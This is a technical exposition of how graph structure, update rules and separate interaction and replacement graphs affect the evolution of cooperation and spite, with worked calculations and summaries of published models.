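The rule that b/c must exceed k applies to large graphs where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Many populations are small, and in most of them some individuals have more neighbours than others. Allen and colleagues found a way to calculate the critical ratio for any graph when selection is weak. Their method allows a sharper test of the overlap argument, by comparing graphs on which competitors constantly play each other with graphs on which they never do. Their main results are for death-birth updating, with payoffs averaged over an individual's neighbours.

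### Tracing two lines of descent until they meet

Under weak selection, strategies spread almost as if each individual's parent were picked at random from the neighbouring sites. If we trace the ancestry of two individuals backwards, at each step one of the two lines of descent, picked at random, moves to a random neighbouring site, until the lines meet in a common ancestor. The average number of steps this takes is the pair's meeting time. If one mutant appears at a random site and there is no selection, the meeting time equals the expected time that the two individuals spend with different strategies. Two individuals with a short meeting time therefore tend to have the same strategy.

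Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times between the two ends of random walks of one, two and three steps. Cooperators do better than individuals two steps away, their competitors, if b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂. The critical ratio is therefore

(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

The cost puts a cooperator at a disadvantage only while its competitor defects, and t₂ measures how long that lasts. The cooperator receives more benefit than its competitor when its own partners cooperate more often than the competitor's partners do, and t₃ − t₁ measures this difference.

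The critical ratio for a ring of six individuals can be worked out by hand. Lines of descent that are one, two and three places apart take on average 5, 8 and 9 steps to meet. For example, lines one place apart are equally likely to meet at the next step or move two places apart, so they take 1 + (0 + 8)/2 = 5 steps. A one-step walk always ends one place away, so t₁ is 5. Half of all two-step walks return to their start and half end two places away, so t₂ is 4. Three quarters of three-step walks end one place away and the rest end three places away, so t₃ is 6. The critical ratio is therefore 4/(6 − 5) = 4, twice as high as on a very long ring.

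For larger regular graphs there is a shortcut. Adding a step to a walk usually brings its ends one step closer to meeting, since it moves one line of descent back by a generation. But if the walk had returned to its start, the extra step separates two lines that had already met, and they need t₁ steps to meet again. In a very long walk these changes must balance. The walk is back at its start with probability 1/N, so t₁/N = (N − 1)/N, and t₁ is N − 1. A one-step walk is never back at its start, so t₂ is N − 2. One two-step walk in k is, so t₃ is N + N/k − 3. The critical ratio is then

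(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

*Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (Taylor, Day and Wild, 2007) had already derived this formula from inclusive fitness, for graphs whose pattern of links looks the same from every individual's position. The formula also predicted the outcome well in simulations with 6 to 20 individuals, even though cooperating reduced an individual's fitness by a tenth of its baseline. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (Chen, 2011) proved the formula for all regular graphs and any number of initial cooperators, provided that they start in random places.

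In a population of 100, the formula gives:

| Neighbours, k | Critical b/c |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 12.3 |
| 40 | 196 |
| 50 | none |
| 60 | −294 |
| 99 | −99 |

If each individual has 50 neighbours, a competitor's partners resemble a cooperator exactly as much as the cooperator's own partners do, so no benefit can put the cooperator ahead. Above 50 neighbours, the competitor's partners resemble the cooperator more than its own partners do, and a larger benefit puts the cooperator further behind.

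A negative ratio therefore rules out cooperation, but selection can still favour spite. If b is negative, a "cooperator" loses c to harm its neighbours, and selection favours this if b/c is below the critical ratio. With 99 neighbours, everyone plays and competes with everyone else, and an individual must do more than 99 units of harm for each unit it loses. This matches the average relatedness of −1/99 in a mixed population of 100. With 60 neighbours, it must do almost three times as much harm.

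### Do triangles make cooperation harder?

In the formula, the critical ratio depends only on the population size, N, and the number of neighbours, k. Triangles (three individuals who are all linked to one another) therefore don't change the ratio, although they make some partners compete.

Consider two lattices of 100 individuals with six neighbours each, whose edges wrap around so that nobody lives at a border. One is a block of 5 × 5 × 4 sites, on which individuals are linked along the three directions and there are no triangles. The other is a flat 10 × 10 lattice made up of triangles. The meeting times give:

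| | Block | Triangular lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of competition with others that is with partners | 0 | 40% |
| Meeting time with a partner | 99 | 99 |
| Meeting time with a competitor who isn't a partner | 118 | 130 |
| Critical b/c | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The meeting times show that partners are, on average, exactly as alike with triangles as without them. This doesn't support the idea that the thresholds are equal because triangles make partners more alike, offsetting the competition that triangles might also create between them.

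The two effects that cancelled on the grid with diagonal neighbours also cancel on the triangular lattice. A helper bears one eighteenth of the losses its partner's success causes, but the other losers are less similar to it than on the block. Reducing the overlap between partners and competitors from 40 per cent to zero therefore doesn't help cooperators.

*Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* extends this result to individuals who don't know how well some of their neighbours are doing. The graph again affects the critical ratio only through its size and degree.

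Triangles can affect the evolution of cooperation if cooperators don't start in random places. Richter (2019), in *Evolution of Cooperation for Multiple Mutant Configurations on All Regular Graphs*, examined every regular graph with up to 14 individuals, with every possible starting arrangement of cooperators. When each individual had few neighbours, the graphs most favourable to cooperation had many short loops and consisted of tight blocks joined at one or two individuals. On these graphs, a cluster of cooperators could take over a block before spreading. Differences between graphs disappear as the population grows, so they matter mainly in small groups.

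### Islands, stars and fans

Other graphs break the link between overlap and cooperation more visibly. The following critical ratios are for large populations, except in the row for the complete graph, on which everyone is linked to everyone else:

| Graph | Who competes for a vacant place | Do they play one another? | Critical b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | The two individuals beside it | No | 2 |
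| Square grid, four neighbours | The four individuals around it | No | 4 |
| Islands of five, rare migration | The rest of the island and, rarely, outsiders | Mostly | 4 |
| Complete graph | Everyone | Yes | −(N − 1) |
| Star | All leaves for the hub; only the hub for a leaf | No | none |
| Two stars linked at their hubs | As on the star, but also the other hub for a hub | No | 5/2 |
| Ceiling fan | All leaves for the hub; the hub and one leaf for a leaf | Partly | 8 |

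The islands have the same critical ratio as the grid, although nearly all competition on them is between partners. When migration is rare, an island usually contains only cooperators or only defectors, so it makes no difference which of its five identical members fills a place. Strategies therefore spread only through migrants. In units of the intensity of selection, a cooperative island has an advantage of 2(b − c) over a defecting one in exchanging migrants, because its members win more places elsewhere and lose fewer at home. But once a migrant has settled, cooperators have a disadvantage of 3(c + b/4) in taking over the island, where c + b/4 is the payoff gap in a mixed group of five, including the penalty for playing one's competitor. The two effects add up to 5b/4 − 5c, which is positive if b/c exceeds 4.

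Overlap therefore harms cooperators on an island, but the exchange of migrants compensates for this, and does so more easily when the islands are smaller. With 100 individuals and very rare migration, the critical ratio is 2,401 for two islands of 50, 10.8 for ten islands of ten and close to 1 for 50 islands of two. Allen and colleagues also found that, for a given number of islands, cooperation evolves most easily when the islands are equally large, although they proved this only in certain cases.

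Close pairs favor cooperation even when the population isn't divided into islands. Suppose links have weights, which determine both how often two individuals play and how likely one is to replace the other. In a large population, everyone has one close companion and three acquaintances, and each link to an acquaintance has weight 1. The critical ratio is 4 if the link to the companion also has weight 1, 3 if it has weight 3, and 1.6 if it has weight 10. When one of two companions dies, the other competes for the empty place mainly with the dead companion's acquaintances, whom it rarely or never plays.

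This may matter for animals that meet many others but prefer a few. In Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses, networks built from every observed association are so dense that they behave like mixed populations. The networks can favour cooperation if they give most weight to preferred companions.

The star is the opposite of the islands. Its partners and competitors are entirely separate, yet cooperation can't evolve. A star consists of a hub linked to many leaves, which have no other links. Leaves interact only with the hub and compete only with each other, to take the hub's place. A cooperating hub helps all leaves equally, so no leaf gains an advantage. A leaf gains nothing by helping the hub either, because the hub faces no competition to fill a leaf's place, whatever its payoff. The benefit b therefore has no effect, while a cooperating leaf's payoff is lower than a defecting leaf's by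 the cost c.

Linking the hubs of two stars lowers the critical ratio to 5/2, or to 2.7 if each star has only ten leaves. When one hub dies, the other competes with the dead hub's leaves to replace it, so its payoff matters. Most of a hub's leaves are its recent descendants, so a cooperating hub receives help from nearly all its partners. The ratio is 3 if the link joins one star's hub to a leaf of the other. If the link joins two leaves, the derivation by Allen and colleagues gives 14/5, although their summary of results lists 3. When the hubs of many stars are all linked, the ratio falls to 3/2, which is less than the average number of neighbours, 2.

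A ceiling fan is a star in which each leaf is also linked to one other leaf. These links add overlap, because linked leaves play each other and compete for the hub's place, and the hub competes with a leaf's partner for that leaf's place. But they also make cooperation possible, because a leaf can now help another leaf, often its parent or offspring, compete with unrelated leaves. The advantage is small, so the critical ratio is 8 for a large fan and 10.3 for one with twenty leaves. A fan with four leaves has a negative ratio.

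The fan has more overlap than the star and also more cooperation. Hauert and Miękisz's rule fails here because separating a helper from its competitors favors cooperation only if the recipient can use the help to produce offspring at the expense of less similar individuals.

### How common are negative ratios?

Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for 1.3 million random graphs with 100 to 150 individuals, which they generated in ten ways. The ratio was positive for 71 per cent of the graphs, so cooperation could evolve there if the benefit was large enough. It was negative for most of the others, which means selection could favour spite. More neighbours generally made cooperation harder and eventually impossible, and every positive ratio was higher than the average number of neighbours.

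The 71 per cent depends on how many links the researchers gave their graphs, so it is not an estimate for natural populations. Small graphs were less favourable. Of the 112 ways to connect six individuals, 43 have a positive ratio, 65 a negative one and 4 neither. Knowing how many neighbours each individual has is not enough to determine the ratio, because those neighbours can be arranged differently.

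Large social networks can have critical ratios close to the average number of links per person. In the Framingham Heart Study, a network of relatives, friends and co-workers with an average of 6.5 links per person, the critical ratio was 8.0. In a sample of Facebook friendships with an average of 43.7 links, it was 48.5. These figures assume that people help everyone they are linked to and copy only those people. People may help only a few of their Facebook friends, in which case the threshold of 48.5 would not apply.

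### Sharing a public good with competitors

Cooperators help only their neighbours in the donation game, but in a public goods game on a graph they also help individuals two steps away, who are their competitors under death-birth updating. If overlap always harmed cooperators, they should do particularly badly in the public goods game.

Wang and Su (2024), in *Spatial public goods games on any population structure*, used meeting times to study how the result differs between types of graph. Each individual hosts a game with its neighbours, so it also plays in every game that a neighbour hosts. In each game, cooperators contribute 1 to a fund, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among the players. In a group of G players, a cooperator gets back r/G of its own contribution, so contributing is a sacrifice only if r is less than G.

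On a large regular graph, cooperation evolves if

r > G²/[G + 2 + (G − 2)C],

where C is the clustering coefficient, the proportion of pairs of an individual's neighbours who are linked to each other. On a square grid with four neighbours, G is 5, C is 0 and r must exceed 25/7, or about 3.6. Individuals therefore contribute even though they get back less than three quarters of what they pay when r is at this threshold.

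On this grid, 5 of every 25 parts of a contribution's proceeds return to the contributor, 8 go to its four neighbours and 12 go to its competitors, the eight individuals two steps away. Ignoring those 12 parts leaves a donation game with a cost of 1 − r/5 and a benefit of 8r/25. For cooperation to be favoured on a large grid, the benefit must be more than four times the cost, which gives r > 25/7, exactly the threshold above. The contributor neither gains nor loses from helping its competitors, because they are also its relatives, and the gain from helping relatives cancels the loss from helping rivals.

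Nearly half of each contribution is therefore wasted. If the competitors' share went to the neighbours instead, r would only need to exceed 2.5. To this extent, the public goods game supports the advice not to help competitors.

In the public goods game, however, triangles make cooperation easier, although they increase the overlap. On large lattices with six neighbours per individual, r must exceed 5.4 for cooperation to be favoured without triangles, but only 4.5 on the triangular lattice. Neighbours on the triangular lattice share other neighbours, so they meet in more games and together receive 49 per cent of each contribution instead of 24 per cent. Less goes to individuals two steps away, whose gains are worth nothing to the contributor on either lattice. In the donation game, triangles can't redirect help this way because all of it already goes to neighbours.

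Wang and Su find that cooperation on the star never evolves in the donation game but does evolve in the public goods game if r exceeds 4. A leaf takes part in two public goods games, one with the hub alone and one with the hub and all other leaves. Contributing to both costs 2. The leaf gets back r/2 from the small game, while its share of the large game gives it no advantage because every competing leaf receives the same amount. A contributing leaf therefore does better than a leaf that doesn't contribute if r/2 exceeds 2.

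Cooperation on the star isn't altruistic, because it evolves only when contributing already benefits the leaf itself. With nine leaves, the large game has ten players, so a leaf gets back r/2 + r/10 from its own contributions and gains overall once r exceeds 3.3. Sharing with competitors makes cooperation harder to evolve. Each competitor also gets a tenth of the return from every contribution to the large game, so selection doesn't favour contributing until r exceeds 4. With very many leaves, the two thresholds coincide at 4.

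Other graphs do support contributions that return less to the contributor than it put in. On a large ceiling fan, r must exceed 27/8, or about 3.4, while a leaf needs an r of 4.5 to get back what it contributes. On two large stars linked at their hubs, r must exceed only 20/11, or about 1.8, while a hub breaks even at 2 and a leaf at 4.

Wang and Su also examined all 12,111 connected graphs of three to eight individuals. Under death-birth updating, 52 per cent of these graphs rule out cooperation in the donation game, but only the complete graphs rule it out in the public goods game. The threshold for r is at most 30 on more than 99 per cent of the graphs. Wang and Su suggest that public goods games could explain why cooperation is so widespread in nature.

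That conclusion goes too far, because a threshold of 30 is very high for such small groups. No game on these graphs has more than eight players, so every contributor gets back more than it puts in once r exceeds 8. The same problem affects the network of 17 barn swallows, where the threshold is about 11. The birds had only six contacts each on average, so a typical game has seven players, and its contributors get back more than they put in at values of r well below 11. A threshold shows that a graph favours sacrifice only if it is lower than the value of r at which contributors get back what they put in.

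The complete graph is the clearest case of harm from overlap. Every game there includes the whole population, so everyone receives the same share and a contributor's payoff is always 1 lower than a defector's. This is true for every value of r, even those at which contributing raises the contributor's own payoff.

### What weak selection leaves out

All these thresholds rely on the game having little influence on who lives next to whom. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* explains that under weak selection, clusters of the same strategy affect whether cooperation succeeds, but the success of cooperation doesn't affect the clusters' shape. Under stronger selection, defectors can break up clusters and cooperators can rebuild them, and meeting times don't capture these changes.

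In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the outcome depended strongly on the intensity of selection. They placed cooperators and defectors at random on a 100 × 100 grid and used death-birth updating. With an intensity of 0.01, the population behaved almost as if selection were absent, and one strategy soon took over. With an intensity of 0.1, the two strategies persisted side by side in shifting patterns. A fixation probability is of little use for describing such a population, since it may be that neither strategy takes over within any relevant time. For selection of arbitrary strength, no efficient method works on every graph unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

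Even where the thresholds are accurate, a benefit-to-cost ratio above the threshold gives cooperators only a slight advantage. For 100 individuals with four neighbours each, c = 1 and an intensity of selection of 0.01, the threshold is 4.3. With b = 5, a single cooperator's chance of taking over the population is about 1.09 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral mutant. With b = 3, which is below the threshold, the chance is about 0.86 per cent.

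## Should partners in the game also be neighbours in reproduction?

On every graph so far, the same links determined who plays with whom and whose offspring can replace whose, but in many populations the two sets of links differ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperation in Networks Where the Learning Environment Differs from the Interaction Environment*, point out that people learn from teachers, parents and friends as well as from those they interact with. Theorists describe such populations with two graphs of the same individuals. The interaction graph links partners in the game, and the replacement graph links individuals whose offspring (or strategies) can replace one another.

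Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Evolutionary graph theory*, found that cooperation evolves most easily when the two graphs are identical. This seems to contradict Hauert and Miękisz's claim that cooperators do better the less their partners and competitors overlap. Hauert has made both claims, since he and Szabó (2025) write in *Phase transitions and symmetry breaking of cooperation on lattices* that "fully overlapping neighborhoods are best for cooperation".

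The statements are compatible because they concern different kinds of overlap. An individual's neighbours on the replacement graph are those whose offspring can take its place, so they are probably its relatives. Whether they also compete with it depends on the update rule.

### The two-graph rule

In Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak's model, everyone has h partners on the interaction graph and g neighbours on the replacement graph, and l individuals are both. Under death-birth updating, the g replacement neighbours of a vacant place compete to fill it. In a large population under weak selection, cooperation evolves if

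b/c > hg/l.

With six partners, six replacement neighbours and two individuals who are both, the benefit must exceed 6 × 6/2 = 18 times the cost for selection to favour cooperation. With six partners, eight replacement neighbours and four who are both, the threshold is 6 × 8/4 = 12. If the two graphs are identical, all three numbers equal k, and the rule becomes the familiar b/c > k. If the graphs share no links, selection does not favour cooperation, however large the benefit.

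The fraction l/(hg) is the probability that a random step along the interaction graph, followed by a random step along the replacement graph, leads back to the start. The first step reaches a partner who is also a replacement neighbour with probability l/h, and the second then returns with probability 1/g. In the example with a threshold of 18, the probability of returning is 1/18.

The rule can also be interpreted in terms of kin selection. On a single graph, a neighbour's gain is worth 1/k as much as the same gain to the helper, after subtracting the effects of competition. Here, a gain to a partner who is also a replacement neighbour is worth 1/g as much, and a gain to any other partner is worth nothing. A cooperator loses c for each of its h partners and gets a return worth b/g from only l of them, so selection favours helping if lb/g exceeds hc.

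Partners are worth so little without shared links because playing a game together doesn't make individuals alike. Under weak selection, similarity comes from common descent, and offspring spread only along the replacement graph. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that replacement neighbours have a relatedness of 1/(g − 1), whereas partners with no link on the replacement graph are no more alike than strangers. With six partners and six replacement neighbours, this gives:

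| Shared links, l | Average relatedness to own partners | Average relatedness to a competitor's partners | Critical b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.044 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 18 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

These figures are for large random graphs, where partners almost never compete for the same vacant place, even if the two graphs are identical. Since partners and competitors are already separate, removing shared links only replaces related partners with unrelated ones.

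The threshold also depends on the update rule. Under imitation, where individuals can also keep their own strategy, it rises to h(g + 2)/l. With four shared links (l), the required ratio is 15 for six partners (h) and eight replacement neighbours (g), and 16 for eight partners and six replacement neighbours. Under death-birth updating, it is 12 in both cases. Under birth-death updating, cooperation never evolves, however the two graphs overlap.

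The result also depends on the game. In the snowdrift game, cooperators persist even without shared links, because each strategy does better when it is rare. In the earlier example, clearing the road is worth 13 and costs 6. If everyone has four partners and four replacement neighbours, Ohtsuki and colleagues' equations for death-birth updating predict that 70 per cent of drivers shovel when the graphs share no links, the same proportion as in a mixed population. This rises to 87 per cent with two shared links and 100 per cent with four.

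### Related partners and rival partners

The difference between the two kinds of overlap is easier to see in the earlier example of a long ring half filled with cooperators. Updating is death-birth, and offspring can spread only to the places beside their parent. When everyone plays the two individuals beside them, cooperators at the border have a payoff b − 2c higher than that of their competitors, as before.

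Now let everyone play the two individuals *two* places away instead. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs around the border are:

| Third cooperator | Second cooperator | Border cooperator | Border defector | Second defector | Third defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the border defector dies, the border cooperator competes with the second defector. If the border cooperator dies, the second cooperator competes with the border defector. In both cases, the cooperator has a payoff of 1 and the defector has 3, because the cooperator has helped the defector it competes with. The cooperator's payoff is lower by 2c, and a larger benefit doesn't narrow this gap because it raises both payoffs equally.

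Cooperators do no better if everyone plays two random strangers from elsewhere on the ring. They no longer help their competitors, but both sides now receive the same help on average, and cooperators are again behind by 2c. The three arrangements compare as follows:

| Partners | Are partners relatives? | Do partners compete for the same places? | Cooperators' average lead at the border |
|---|---|---|---|
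| The two individuals beside it | Yes | No | b − 2c |
| The two individuals two places away | Yes | Yes | −2c |
| Two random strangers | No | No | −2c |

Cooperation can evolve only in the first arrangement, which is also the only one with identical graphs. Partners are relatives in both the first and second arrangements, but in the second they also compete and cooperation fails, which supports Hauert and Miękisz. Partners don't compete in either the first or third arrangement, but in the third they are not relatives and cooperation fails, which supports Ohtsuki and colleagues.

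Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007) conclude in a companion letter, *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, that cooperation thrives when "our interaction partners are also our role models". This conclusion depends on how people choose a role model. Under death-birth updating, someone about to change strategy ignores their own payoff, compares their partners with one another, and tends to copy the most successful. If people instead compared themselves with their partners and switched when a partner had done better, helping a partner would make the helper look worse in that comparison.

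### Meeting times on two graphs

The two-graph rule comes from an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours and ignores loops in the graph. Allen and colleagues' method doesn't need this approximation, and it allows separate graphs provided the replacement graph is connected, meaning that offspring can eventually reach every site from any other.

As on a single graph, the method uses the meeting times of lines of descent. Let t(n, m) be the average meeting time between the ends of a walk that takes n steps on the replacement graph and then m on the interaction graph. Lines of descent follow only the replacement graph, so the interaction graph affects which pairs are compared but not how long they take to meet. The critical ratio for death-birth updating is

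(b/c)* = t(2, 0) / [t(2, 1) − t(0, 1)].

This has the same form as the ratio for a single graph. A cooperator's competitors are still two steps away on the replacement graph, but those competitors' partners are now one further step away, on the interaction graph.

For regular graphs, the denominator follows from the same shortcut as before. Starting from an individual and one of its partners, two added steps on the replacement graph shorten the meeting time by 2. But after the first of them, the walk is back at its start with probability l/(hg), and the second then separates two lines that had already met, which adds Nl/(hg) to the average. Since t(2, 0) is N − 2, the result is

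(b/c)* = (N − 2) / [Nl/(hg) − 2].

In a large population this becomes hg/l, which confirms Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule. The shortcut assumes that the order of steps on the two graphs doesn't matter on average. This holds exactly for lattices that look the same from every site, and approximately for large random graphs.

The formula also explains a discrepancy in Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations. They generated 3,000 pairs of random graphs for each combination of h, g and l, and placed a single cooperator among defectors 5,000 times on each pair. At every cost they tried, they therefore had 15 million runs from which to estimate how often the cooperator's descendants took over. The simulated thresholds had the predicted order, but cooperation needed a somewhat larger benefit than the rule implied. In terms of c/b, the thresholds were too low by about 0.018 with 100 individuals and by about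 0.0035 with 500. Ohtsuki and colleagues attributed this to population size. Converted back to b/c, their thresholds agree closely with the formula for finite populations:

| h, g, l | hg/l | Simulated, N = 500 | Formula, N = 500 | Simulated, N = 100 | Formula, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 2 | 18 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 26.6 | 27.6 |
| 6, 8, 4 | 12 | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 8.6 |

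The correction is large when few links are shared. With 100 individuals, cooperation is impossible once hg/l reaches 50.

Meeting times also settle a case that the approximation doesn't describe correctly. Suppose that individuals on a square grid play their four diagonal neighbours, while offspring spread to the four nearest sites. The graphs share no links, so the two-graph rule predicts that cooperation can't evolve. Diagonal neighbours are close relatives, although the reasoning behind the rule treats them as being as different as strangers. They are also close competitors, accounting for two thirds of an individual's competition with others. The formula shows that these two effects cancel. With no shared links, the denominator is −2 whether partners live on the next diagonal or on the far side of the grid, so cooperation can't evolve however large the benefit.

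Under birth-death updating, competitors are only one step apart on the replacement graph, so the walk has no second step that could separate lineages that have already met. The same calculation then gives cooperators a disadvantage of c + b/(N − 1), as on a single graph, regardless of how many links the two graphs share.

### Learning from beyond one's partners

All these results assume weak selection. In the same year, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods*, reported that cooperation could increase when the graphs differed. They simulated 40,000 individuals on a square lattice, each playing its four nearest neighbours. A randomly chosen individual then compared its payoff with that of a random learning neighbour, and the better the neighbour had done, the more likely the individual was to copy it.

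When individuals could also learn from the four diagonal neighbours, cooperation increased markedly, and cooperators eliminated defectors if the cost of cooperating was low enough. Learning from individuals still further away helped less. When individuals could learn from the whole population and updated one at a time, cooperators died out at any positive cost. Wu and Wang also found that cooperation peaked at an intermediate amount of information when some individuals had many more learning neighbours than others.

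They attribute the disagreement with Ohtsuki and colleagues to the update rule and to strong selection, and both differences matter. Under their rule, which Allen and Nowak (2014) call pairwise comparison in *Games on graphs*, individuals compete directly with their replacement neighbours, as they do under birth-death updating. If the interaction and replacement graphs are identical, these neighbours are also their partners in the game. If diagonal neighbours are added to the replacement graph, half of the comparisons are with individuals they haven't played.

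The peak could then reflect a trade-off between the two kinds of overlap. A wider learning neighbourhood makes partners less important as competitors, but it also spreads copies of a strategy more widely, which breaks up clusters of cooperators. Wu and Wang didn't test this explanation, and it can't apply under weak selection, where pairwise comparison rules out cooperation for any combination of the two graphs.

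### Partners beside, rivals on the diagonal

Hauert and Szabó went further and separated the two neighbourhoods completely. Their individuals also live on a square lattice and play their four nearest neighbours, but each compares its payoff only with its diagonal neighbours. If the lattice is coloured like a chessboard, individuals on black squares play only those on white squares and compete only with others on black squares. The lattice therefore contains two subpopulations that help or exploit each other but never replace each other.

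An individual with payoff U copies a competitor with payoff V with probability

1 / [1 + e^(−(V − U)/K)],

where K is the noise. With b set to 1, a competitor that is ahead by 0.1 gets copied 73 per cent of the time if K is 0.1, but only 55 per cent of the time if K is 0.5. More noise means weaker selection.

Cooperators survived above a b/c ratio of about 47 when individuals competed with their nearest neighbours at a noise level of K = 0.1, and above about 25 when they competed with diagonal neighbours at K = 0.5. The difference can't be attributed to separation alone, because the noise also differed. On the ordinary lattice, noise alone changes the threshold, and cooperators survive at the highest costs when K is about 0.3.

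Separation had a clearer effect on spite. Suppose that cooperating gives the cooperator 0.04 in each game, in addition to the 1 its partner receives. Defecting then harms both players, but the partner more. A lone defector among cooperators gets 4 from its four partners. Each of those partners gets 3 from its other partners and 0.16 from cooperating, a total of 3.16. On the ordinary lattice these partners are also the defector's competitors, so it outscores all of them. On the divided lattice it competes with its diagonal neighbours, who earn 4.16 because all their partners cooperate, so it scores less than they do.

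The simulation results matched this reasoning. On the ordinary lattice at K = 0.1, spiteful defectors persisted until cooperating was worth about 0.07 per game to the cooperator, but they remained rare because adjacent defectors also harm each other. Spite disappeared on the divided lattice. This supports Hauert and Miękisz, although the persistence of spite on the ordinary lattice is unusual. Hauert and Szabó note that it doesn't occur on lattices where an individual's neighbours are also neighbours of one another.

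### How cooperation survives without shared links

Cooperators survived in the simulations on the divided lattice, even though its interaction and replacement graphs have no links in common and the two-graph rule therefore implies that cooperation should be impossible. Allen and colleagues' formula doesn't strictly apply, because the replacement graph falls into two separate parts, but the reasoning behind it leads to the same conclusion. Lines of descent on black squares never meet those on white squares, so partners can't be relatives, and under weak selection nothing else makes them alike.

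Cooperators survived because selection was strong enough for payoffs to affect where each strategy persisted. A cooperator earns 4b − 4c if all its partners cooperate and loses 4c if they all defect. Clusters of cooperators on black squares therefore last longest where they overlap with clusters of cooperators on white squares, because each cluster helps sustain the other. Partners come to resemble one another without common descent. This resembles reciprocity, except that no individual remembers or responds to what a partner did.

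The best evidence for this explanation comes from a closely related model of mutualism, or cooperation between species, such as that between some plants and the root microbes that supply them with nitrogen. Members of different species can't be relatives in the relevant sense, and individuals compete mostly with their own species. Hauert and Szabó (2024), in *Spontaneous symmetry breaking of cooperation between species*, placed two species on parallel lattices, one species on each. Each individual plays five members of the other species (the one directly opposite and that one's four neighbours) and competes with its four neighbours in its own species.

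In a fully mixed population, cooperators die out in both species because cooperators and defectors of the same species receive equal help from the other species. On the two lattices, with K = 0.1, cooperators survived if b/c exceeded about 44. Just above this threshold, the clusters of cooperators in the two species matched almost perfectly, and a cooperator rarely faced a defector.

If payoffs create the match between partners, a lot of noise should destroy it, because at very high noise copying becomes random and the two subpopulations change independently. On the divided lattice with b/c at 200, cooperators disappeared when noise was high, as the results for weak selection predict. They also disappeared when noise was very low.

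At equal noise (K = 0.1), the threshold was 44 with two species and 47 on the ordinary lattice, where partners are relatives but also competitors. However, individuals had five partners in one model and four in the other. Hauert and Szabó's 2024 paper also used an earlier single-species estimate that corresponds to a ratio of about 38, which would reverse the order. The thresholds are therefore similar, but the comparison does not show which arrangement is better for cooperators. Even the similarity is surprising, since mutualists get no help from kinship.

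### Unequal cooperation

On the ordinary lattice, cooperation increases steadily as it becomes cheaper. With separate competitors, cheaper cooperation eventually makes the two sides unequal, even though they begin under identical rules. The approximate values of b/c at which this happened were:

| Outcome | Divided lattice, K = 0.5 | Two species, K = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators die out | Below 25 | Below 44 |
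| Both sides cooperate equally often | 25 to 135 | 44 to 460 |
| One side cooperates more than the other | 135 to 560 | 460 to 2,400 |
| Usually, one side cooperates and the other defects | Above 560 | Above 2,400 |

Chance determines which side cooperates more. The other side then has higher payoffs on average, but it can't displace the side it exploits, because the two don't compete. Suppose everyone on white squares defects and b/c is 200. A cooperator on a black square gets nothing back, but neither do its competitors, so its payoff is only 4c, or 0.02, lower than a defector's. At K = 0.5 it copies that defector 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if their payoffs were equal.

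Separate competition therefore protects cooperators from their exploiters, but it also protects exploiters from losing places to those cooperators. In the two-species model, overall cooperation across both species stayed at about 50 per cent after one species came to mostly produce help and the other to mostly consume it.

This state is not stable everywhere. Where one side cooperates and the other defects, the cooperators give help without getting any back, so defection can spread among them until both sides defect. Small matched clusters of cooperators can then invade, because they help each other while the defectors around them get nothing. Once both sides cooperate, a defector on either side does better by receiving help without giving any, which leads back to one-sided cooperation.

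As the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation (b/c) rises, this cycle produces larger but rarer bursts of defection. In one burst in the two-species model, with b/c at about 1,700, a patch where both species defected expanded and then gave way to cooperators within about 5,000 generations. On small lattices, a burst can eliminate one strategy from a whole side. Hauert and Szabó describe two runs on a divided lattice of a million sites. One ended with everyone defecting, and the other ended with everyone cooperating on one side and defecting on the other. On a lattice four times as large, cooperation recovered from similar crashes.

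Both models assume that the two sides are equally numerous, reproduce at the same rate and face the same costs and benefits. Real mutualists seldom match so closely. Hauert and Szabó note that generation times can differ by orders of magnitude and that a whole population of one species may live on a single member of another. If the microbes on one plant rarely reach other plants, they compete mainly with microbes that share their host and the benefits it provides. Helping the plant then also helps their competitors, even though the plant is a different species.
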